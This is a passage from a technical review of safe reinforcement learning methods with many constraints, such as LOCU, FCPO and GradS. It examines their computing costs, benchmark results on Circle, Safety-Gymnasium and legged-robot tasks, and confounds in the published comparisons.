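If the policy violates some limits, *LOCU* takes the gradients of the violated costs in the new coordinates and finds their shortest weighted average, using non-negative weights. Moving against this average lowers every violated cost in the linear model. The solver also keeps the other costs within their limits.

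This recovery direction still depends on the units of the costs. It lowers every cost with a positive weight by the same number of units, provided that no satisfied limit restricts the direction. A reduction of 0.05 is half of an energy limit of 0.10 kilowatt-hours, but only 0.2% of a limit of 25 collisions. Dividing each cost by its limit would remove this dependence, but the direction would still ignore how large each violation is.

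If the gradients of the violated constraints point in exactly opposite directions, their shortest average can be zero, and *LOCU* takes no step. For the robot that must inspect 20 rooms with too little energy, *LOCU* could stall at a trade-off between the two violations, and where training began would determine which trade-off.

### Computing cost and missing guarantees

*LOCU* needs m + 1 natural gradients for every update. Each takes ten conjugate gradient iterations in the paper's experiments, and each iteration takes one or two backward passes through the network. With nine constraints, an update therefore takes 100 to 200 passes, compared with 10 to 20 for a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which needs one natural gradient. The number of inner products between the gradients grows with m², but each takes little compute.

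The table shows training times in minutes and seconds for two versions of a task in which a ball moves in a circle. The SDAC row gives times for training with only that method's policy update.

| Method | 2 constraints | 9 constraints |
|---|---|---|
| LOCU | 17:08 | 25:02 |
| SDAC | 18:20 | 25:40 |
| CRPO | 17:23 | 22:53 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian with PID control | 16:27 | 17:05 |

Much of this increase comes from processing the constraints one after another. In a parallel implementation of a similar task, going from 6 to 15 constraints added only 25 seconds to *LOCU*'s run of 10 minutes and 19 seconds. Because F is the same for every constraint, an approximate inverse of the kind used in KFCPO could also be applied to all the gradients at once. *LOCU* proposes this but does not test it.

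Grouping also cannot remove every near-dependence. Three gradients in one plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, have pairwise cosines of at most 0.71, so a threshold of 0.95 leaves them in separate groups. But the middle gradient is an exact linear combination of the other two, so NᵀFN is singular. *LOCU* then adds a small constant to the matrix's diagonal and raises its smallest eigenvalues, which makes the calculation stable but approximate.

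*LOCU* has no global convergence guarantee, which its limitations section says is also true of other second-order trust-region methods. Its proofs cover only single local steps. For example, they show that the recovery step lowers all the violated costs in the linear model, but not that repeated steps lead to a feasible or optimal policy.

### FCPO: a penalty inside the trust region

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for a recovery rule. Their algorithm, FCPO, allows a step to exceed the limits at a price. Within the trust region, it maximises

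predicted return − σ Σ_i max(0, predicted J_i − d_i).

Every step in the trust region is now allowed, so the local problem always has a solution. If σ is at least the largest optimal multiplier, the penalty does not change the optimum of a feasible problem.

The constant σ therefore caps each constraint's weight. In the paper's tests, values from 5 to 40 gave similar results, but a suitable σ depends on the units. A correct energy multiplier of 0.3 parcels per watt-hour equals 300 parcels per kilowatt-hour. With σ = 40, the robot would respect the energy limit if energy were measured in watt-hours but exceed it if energy were measured in kilowatt-hours.

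The penalty has a kink at each limit, which makes it hard to optimise directly. FCPO handles this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which repeats three updates:

1. Improve the policy under a smooth quadratic penalty.
2. Update a slack variable ξ_i for each constraint, which is negative when the step may exceed the limit.
3. Update each multiplier, λ_i ← λ_i + ρ (predicted J_i − d_i + ξ_i), where ρ is a step size.

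FCPO therefore uses multipliers again, but it can update them several times on one batch. Sun and colleagues show that the resulting weight on each cost has terms for the accumulated error, the current error and the change in error, as in PID control. The update loop stops early if the policy moves too far from the old one, possibly before the multipliers have settled.

FCPO's bound on violations is CPO's bound plus any excess the penalty still allows, so it is no tighter. In practice, FCPO also replaces the exact trust region with PPO's clipping and a check on the KL divergence. This avoids computing F, which made CPO's runs 22–32% longer in the paper's comparison.

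Although the equations cover any number of constraints, the experiments used a single cost limit of 25. In the final evaluation, FCPO's average cost was within the limit in six of eight tasks, compared with four for CPO and three for PPO with PID-controlled multipliers. FCPO exceeded the limit in both tasks where a robot drives to goals, with average costs of 30 and 31. The evaluation used ten random seeds, but the models came from training with one fixed seed, so the counts are weak evidence of how reliably each method trains. In one task, CPO's results are identical to the last digit to those of the penalty method P3O, which suggests a copying error.

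## Benchmark results as constraints are added

Several methods, including FCPO, have equations that cover any number of constraints but were tested with only one, partly because of the available benchmarks. To test GradS and *LOCU*, researchers adapted tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, two collections of simulated robot tasks. These tasks originally had a single cost. Yao and colleagues had to add the other costs in 2023, and *LOCU* extended their versions in 2026.

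### Tasks and measures

Most of the results come from the Circle task, in which a ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path. The reward is roughly proportional to speed along the circle and highest near the intended radius. Yao and colleagues added up to three indicator costs to the task, for crossing a boundary, exceeding a maximum speed and falling below a minimum speed.

v2 has the boundary and maximum speed constraints, and v3 adds a minimum speed constraint. Yao and colleagues expect the first two to be redundant, since a fast agent leaves the permitted area more easily, and they expect the two speed constraints to conflict.

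Their main safety measure is the worst normalised cost,

max_i J_i / d_i,

which is at most 1 if the agent meets every limit. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, use the same measure for agents that learn from stored data, because their costs also have different scales.

This maximum tends to rise as constraints are added, even if training is no less stable. Suppose each normalised cost varies independently around its limit of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest cost in each run then averages 1.06 with two costs, 1.08 with three and 1.15 with nine. Adding a constraint that the agent violates can also raise the maximum, even if the older costs don't change. A higher maximum therefore doesn't show that the new constraint disturbed the others.

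### From two constraints to three

Yao and colleagues tested Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Like SAC, DDPG learns from stored experience. Each result averages five training runs, with 20 test episodes. The table shows return and worst normalised cost for the four ways of weighting constraint gradients, averaged over the four algorithms.

| Robot and constraints | Equal weights | Random choice | Most violated | GradS |
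|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 2 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 | 250 / 1.10 |
| Ball, 3 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 | 293 / 0.77 |
| Car, 2 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 | 217 / 1.11 |
| Car, 3 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 | 197 / 0.72 |
| Drone, 2 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 | 367 / 0.92 |
| Drone, 3 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 | 551 / 1.01 |

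These averages are calculated from each algorithm's results, because several of the averages printed in the paper do not match those results. For example, for the ball with two constraints, the paper prints an average return of 200.61 for the most-violated rule, but the four results average 250.61. The correct figure puts that rule level with GradS. The printed average costs for equal weights are all correct.

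With equal weights, the worst cost rose on all three robots when the minimum speed was added. The results for each algorithm, with the spread the paper reports, are less uniform:

| Equal weights | Ball, 2 → 3 | Car, 2 → 3 | Drone, 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.88 ± 0.17 → 1.02 ± 0.54 | 0.61 ± 0.26 → 3.13 ± 3.33 | 0.80 ± 0.16 → 1.54 ± 0.14 |
| TRPO | 1.01 ± 0.04 → 1.09 ± 0.13 | 1.03 ± 0.11 → 1.18 ± 0.66 | 0.89 ± 0.09 → 2.01 ± 0.10 |
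| SAC | 1.18 ± 0.29 → 3.57 ± 0.06 | 5.57 ± 12.24 → 5.23 ± 0.98 | 0.71 ± 0.45 → 1.48 ± 0.79 |
| DDPG | 1.03 ± 0.15 → 1.04 ± 0.15 | 1.00 ± 0.14 → 2.20 ± 1.65 | 0.94 ± 0.14 → 1.98 ± 0.48 |

The cost rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of robot and algorithm. With two constraints, seven combinations had a worst cost of at most 1, and with three constraints none did.

SAC distorts two of the averages. Averaged over the other three algorithms, the ball's cost goes from 0.97 to 1.05, which is well within the spread, and the car's goes from 0.88 to 2.17, a larger rise than in the average over all four. The evidence is clearest for the drone, whose cost rose by a similar amount with every algorithm.

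SAC's cost of 5.57 on the car with two constraints may come from a single bad run. If the spread of 12.24 is the sample standard deviation across the five runs, it is close to 12.45, the largest possible for five non-negative costs with that average. One run at about 27 times the limit and four at about 0.1 times the limit would produce these figures.

Some of the high costs probably come from agents that never learned the task, and the costs of such agents need not oscillate. With three constraints and equal weights, SAC earned a return of only 0.06 on the ball, and its worst cost of 3.57 hardly varied. This fits an agent that barely moves and so violates the minimum-speed constraint at almost every step. Yao and colleagues similarly describe conflicting constraints trapping the policy near its starting behaviour.

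### How much GradS helped

With three constraints, GradS earned more reward than equal weights in all 12 combinations. Its worst cost was lower in 11 combinations and equal in the other. GradS kept its worst cost at or below 1 in eight combinations, and equal weights did so in none.

The results with two constraints are more ambiguous. GradS again averaged a higher return than equal weights on every robot, but its worst cost was also higher in seven of the 12 combinations. Since GradS applies less constraint pressure for the same multipliers, some of its extra return may come from weaker enforcement. Weaker enforcement alone would not explain the three-constraint results, where GradS improved both return and cost. A lower dual learning rate might also have helped some of the equal-weight runs, if large multipliers had stalled them.

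The gap between GradS and random choice is harder to explain. With only two constraints, GradS either keeps both and draws one at random, as random choice does, or keeps one at random and halves its weight. According to the published formulas, the only difference is that GradS sometimes applies less pressure to satisfy the constraints. Yet its average worst cost was 1.10 on the ball and 0.92 on the drone, compared with 2.21 for random choice on both. The two implementations may differ in some way the formulas do not capture, or the multipliers may have behaved very differently.

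### Why return sometimes rose

With GradS and DDPG, the ball's return rose from 170 to 395 after the third constraint was added, while its worst cost stayed near 1. With equal weights and DDPG, the return rose from 177 to 355. A new constraint cannot increase the best possible return if the other limits stay the same, so either those limits changed between the two versions, or training with two constraints ended far below the best possible return.

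The second explanation is plausible because the Circle task rewards speed. A minimum speed conflicts with the maximum speed, but it also pushes a slow agent towards the task, much as the success constraint did in the experiments by Roy and colleagues. v3 therefore differs from v2 in more than the number of constraints.

### Safety-Gymnasium

The cost increase is absent in Safety-Gymnasium. Yao and colleagues used only PPO there, since other algorithms, such as SAC, already struggle with the original single-cost tasks. A simple Point robot or a car had to drive to goals without hitting obstacles, under the same kinds of speed limits. The entries are again return and worst normalised cost:

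| Robot and constraints | Equal weights | Random choice | Most violated | GradS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 2 | 1.5 / 1.03 | 18.3 / 1.75 | 6.8 / 1.39 | 16.7 / 0.84 |
| Point, 3 | 7.3 / 0.85 | 19.1 / 1.68 | 1.4 / 1.19 | 18.1 / 1.04 |
| Car, 2 | 0.2 / 1.12 | 31.4 / 1.03 | 2.7 / 1.20 | 30.6 / 1.11 |
| Car, 3 | −2.2 / 1.28 | 9.8 / 1.93 | −1.2 / 1.63 | 2.2 / 0.98 |

With equal weights, the average worst cost was 1.08 with two constraints and 1.07 with three. The spreads for the individual robots ranged from 0.29 to 0.64, so a moderate rise or fall would be hard to detect. These agents had also learned very little with two constraints, so their performance could not fall much when a third was added.

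GradS did worse here than in the Circle tasks. On the car, adding the third constraint cut its return from 30.6 to 2.2, with a spread of 5.2. On the Point robot, GradS maintained its return, but its worst cost was 1.04 with a spread of 0.81, so compliance varied widely.

The car's results may also contain a copying error, because the returns the paper gives for GradS (2.22 ± 5.20) and equal weights (−2.22 ± 5.20) differ only in sign. Similarly, in the Circle results for SAC on the car with two constraints, the returns for random choice (146.39 ± 57.96) and the most-violated rule (46.39 ± 57.96) differ only in the leading 1.

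### Adding similar limits

Yao and colleagues also varied the number of constraints by adding limits with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions to the three-constraint ball task. Each setting had five training runs and ten test episodes per run. Equal weights and the most-violated rule had difficulty producing safe policies. Policies trained with random choice earned reward but broke the limits. GradS performed consistently as the number of constraints changed.

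*LOCU* repeated this kind of test with other baselines. Four of them combined PPO or TRPO, using PID-controlled multipliers, with either equal weights or GradS. The rest were CRPO, PCRPO (a variant of CRPO with a soft switch), and the policy update from SDAC. Each result is an average over five training runs and 100 test episodes.

With two constraints, *LOCU* met every limit on all three robots. Among the methods that met the limits, it earned the highest return on the ball and drone and a competitive return on the car. Both PPO versions failed to follow the circle reliably, so the later comparisons omit them.

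This conflicts with the earlier tests by Yao and colleagues, in which PPO with GradS learned all three two-constraint Circle tasks, with worst costs between 0.88 and 1.04. The later study used the code released with GradS, but its settings, such as the PID gains of 0.15, 0.005 and 0.1, may explain the difference. If so, PPO-Lagrangian's success with as few as two constraints depends heavily on tuning.

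The next experiment raised the ball's minimum speed to as much as 80% of the reference speed v_max and kept the maximum at 100%. *LOCU* lost about 21% of its return and met the limits. The baselines lost 26–49% and often violated a limit. A higher minimum speed probably excludes few of the best policies, since the reward already favours high speed, so much of the loss may come from slower learning. Agents had to escape from low speeds before they could follow the circle, which left less training time to improve the return.

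To increase the number of constraints, *LOCU* then used these limits, with speeds as percentages of v_max:

| Constraints | Minimum speeds | Maximum speeds | Boundary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 60, 65 | 100, 95 | 6.0, 6.5 |
| 9 | 60, 65, 70 | 100, 95, 90 | 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 |

Only the added boundaries are redundant, since an agent that stays within 6.0 also stays within 6.5 and 7.0. The added speed limits are tighter than the originals and shrink the permitted range from 60–100% to 70–90%, so the task becomes harder as constraints are added.

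In this test, *LOCU* again lost about 21% of its return while meeting the limits. The baselines lost 13–32% and often violated them. If return is proportional to speed and the agent travels near the maximum, lowering that maximum by 10% would by itself reduce return by about 10%. Roughly half of the 21% loss could then come from the tighter speed limit rather than from training with more constraints. The smaller losses among the baselines are hard to interpret as better performance, because an agent can earn more return by breaking the speed limit.

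In its results, *LOCU* describes one labelled limit of each type as the tightest, but the speed limits it labels are the original ones, which are the loosest. An agent whose cost is within the labelled speed limit may therefore still exceed the added ones.

An ablation, which removes parts of an algorithm to see what each contributes, suggests why *LOCU* worked. Without Löwdin orthogonalisation, it converged more slowly than CPO and recovered its return only late in training. Removing screening and compression as well made early training vary strongly between seeds, and some runs ended with less than half the full method's return. Near-parallel gradients therefore appear to affect training even in a method with no persistent multipliers.

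GradS added little to training time. In the timing tests in *LOCU*, it added 78 seconds to a PPO run of about 17 minutes with two constraints, and 72 seconds to a PPO run of about 22 minutes with nine. TRPO runs took no longer with GradS than without it.

### PID gains with three constraints

In experiments with one cost, Stooke and colleagues found that an integral gain could be off by a factor of ten or more and still give good results. *LOCU* ran a similar sweep on the three-constraint ball task, using PPO with GradS. The sweep covered two proportional gains, five integral gains between 0.0001 and 1, and three derivative gains, with five seeds for each combination, for a total of 150 runs.

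The boundary cost stayed relatively stable only within a narrow range of gains, such as integral gains around 0.001. *LOCU* suggests that coupling between constraints weakens the robustness seen with a single constraint.

However, each curve for the integral gain averages 30 runs across six settings of the proportional and derivative gains, so a few bad settings could make a workable integral gain look unstable. The test also compares a new task with older results from other tasks, so it does not isolate the effect of the number of constraints.

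Another doubt is that the printed update rule adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous multiplier, whereas the controller described by Stooke and colleagues sets the multiplier equal to their sum. Under the printed rule, the proportional gain acts as an integral gain, and the integral gain multiplies a sum of sums. The multiplier then lags further behind the cost, which can make oscillations grow. The baselines ran on existing code, so the error may be only in the printed formula.

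### Three and six constraints on legged robots

Tasks with legged robots test more varied constraints. In one set, the two-legged robot Cassie and the four-legged robot Laikago had to walk at a commanded speed under three constraints, which limited how often the body tilted by more than 15 degrees, the body sank too low, or the feet touched the ground at the wrong time. Every run violated several of these limits at the start.

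*LOCU* and SDAC's update earned the best returns on both robots and met all the limits. PCRPO did not converge reliably. It had no official code release, so the comparison used a reimplementation based on the published description.

In the harder task, Cassie had to walk to a series of goals on a map with eight circular hazards. The task kept Cassie's three constraints and added limits on speed, contact with hazards and energy use. SDAC's update had handled the three-constraint tasks well, but it recovered poorly from the initial violations in this one.

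The reason seems to be the large differences in gradient scale described in the previous section, which the three-constraint tasks did not have. SDAC's quadratic program was meant to reduce all active costs, regardless of the size of each violation.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two cost gradients are perpendicular, with lengths 30 and 1, and F is the identity matrix. The shortest step that lowers both costs by one unit moves 1/30 along the first gradient's direction and 1 along the second's. The weak gradient gets 900 times the weight of the strong one and accounts for nearly the whole step. In a trust region of radius 1, the first cost falls by about one unit, although a step aimed only at that cost could have lowered it by 30. Recovery is therefore slow if the first cost is far above its limit.

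In the *LOCU* experiments, switching to the Clarabel solver improved recovery somewhat, so the original solver may have contributed to the poor recovery. But the weights were still badly distributed, even though Clarabel flagged almost no updates as inaccurate.

Clarabel did better in the reduced coordinates that *LOCU* constructs. That version exceeded some limits, but of all the alternatives it came closest to the full method in both return and compliance. The result supports using the reduced coordinates but doesn't isolate their effect, because the two Clarabel versions also used different recovery methods. The full-dimensional version minimised the total excess over all the constraints, while the reduced version minimised the excess only for violated constraints and enforced the rest.

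The comparison also does not show that six constraints are too many for SDAC's update. Adding constraints changed the mix of gradient scales as well as the number of constraints, and the baselines did not include a version of SDAC with rescaled gradients.

### Tests with more than six constraints

*LOCU* gives no results from other methods on the 18-constraint Cassie test described earlier. During the first fifth of training, an average of 9.5 constraints were active, compared with the final average of 4.9, and the algorithm searched in 5.7 dimensions. It also ignored an average of 2.5 constraints per update because their gradients were close to zero.

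Other methods were also run on the parallel implementation of a Circle task with up to 15 constraints, mainly to compare running times. Going from six constraints to 15 added seven seconds to TRPO-Lagrangian's run of about ten minutes. PPO-Lagrangian took between 16 and 21 minutes with 15 constraints, depending on minibatch size, so the second-order methods were faster in this test.

FPMCO's developers tested it on Safe Constrained Isaac Gym, a benchmark they introduced with the algorithm in August 2025. Frontiers Journals announced favourable results but did not give scores or the number of constraints, so the announcement is little help in judging how performance changes as constraints are added.

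Ni and colleagues varied the constraint limits as well as the number of constraints. They tested a Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that learns from stored episodes and takes the remaining cost budgets as inputs. It severely exceeded its limits when given combinations of budgets that were not in its training data. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a faster type of sequence model, helped, but the agent still could not satisfy all the constraints when several budgets changed at once. These agents have no Lagrange multipliers, so failures with multiple constraints can have causes other than oscillating multipliers.

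### Confounds

Duplicating limits is an easy way to test whether an algorithm can cope with overlapping constraints, but it is a poor substitute for adding constraints that concern different things. Nine limits on speed and position may involve only two or three distinct directions in policy space. The Cassie task has only six constraints, but they are more varied, and SDAC's update failed there after doing well with three constraints.

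Adding copies of a constraint also changes the strength of the multiplier updates. In the linear model, three copies act like one constraint with three times the dual learning rate. *LOCU* lists a single set of PID gains for each Lagrangian baseline on the Circle tasks, whether the task had two constraints or nine. A baseline that becomes unstable with these gains might recover with smaller ones. An engineer may reasonably prefer a method that doesn't need retuning, but instability at fixed gains doesn't show that the Lagrangian method cannot work with many constraints.

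The same problem affects the comparison between GradS and equal weights. A fairer test would tune the dual learning rate separately for each method and each number of constraints, with the same number of training runs for each. This could show whether GradS gains from selecting gradients or from applying less pressure to satisfy the constraints.

All the main comparisons come from people testing their own methods, often on tasks they designed. SDAC's update matched *LOCU* on locomotion tasks from SDAC's own research group, but failed on the goal task that *LOCU* introduced. Developers know the best settings for their own algorithm and build tasks around the weakness it addresses. Baselines with the same name can also differ. The "CRPO" of Yao and colleagues is their Lagrangian variant, whereas *LOCU* uses a multiplier-free version that prioritises the largest violations.

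The headline scores do not measure oscillation. If the limit is 1, a cost that swings between 0.5 and 1.5 can have the same average as a cost that stays at the limit. For the Circle tasks, *LOCU* averages the last five saved policies of each run, which makes the scores less dependent on a lucky final policy but can also hide swings between those policies. Measuring instability would require the true cost of each successive policy, or at least the size of the swings and the total cost above the limit over the whole run.

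### Methods and outcomes

The table lists the main tests by number of constraints. A "combination" is one of the 12 pairings of robot and algorithm, and it counts as compliant if its average worst cost, as printed, is at most 1.

| Method | Constraints | Task | Training runs | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2, then 3 | Circle, three robots | 5 per combination | Compliant combinations fell from 7 to 0 | Yao and colleagues |
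| GradS | 2, then 3 | Circle, three robots | 5 per combination | Compliant combinations rose from 5 to 8 | Yao and colleagues |
| PPO with GradS | 2, then 3 | Driving to goals, two robots | 5 per robot | Return held on Point and collapsed on the car | Yao and colleagues |
| PPO with PID control, with and without GradS | 2 | Circle, three robots | 5 per robot | Did not follow the circle reliably | *LOCU* |
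| LOCU and SDAC's update | 3 | Walking, Cassie and Laikago | 5 per robot | Best returns, all limits met | *LOCU* |
| SDAC's update | 6 | Cassie walking to goals | 5 | Poor recovery from tilt and height violations | *LOCU* |
| TRPO with PID control, CRPO, PCRPO and SDAC's update | 3 to 9 | Circle, ball | 5 per setting | Return fell by 13–32%, with frequent violations | *LOCU* |
| LOCU | 3 to 9 | Circle, ball | 5 per setting | Return fell by about 21%, all limits met | *LOCU* |
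| LOCU | 18 | Cassie walking to goals | 5 | Return kept, all limits met at the end | *LOCU* |
| FPMCO | Several | Safe Constrained Isaac Gym | Not stated | Higher rewards than other algorithms while respecting the limits | Frontiers Journals |
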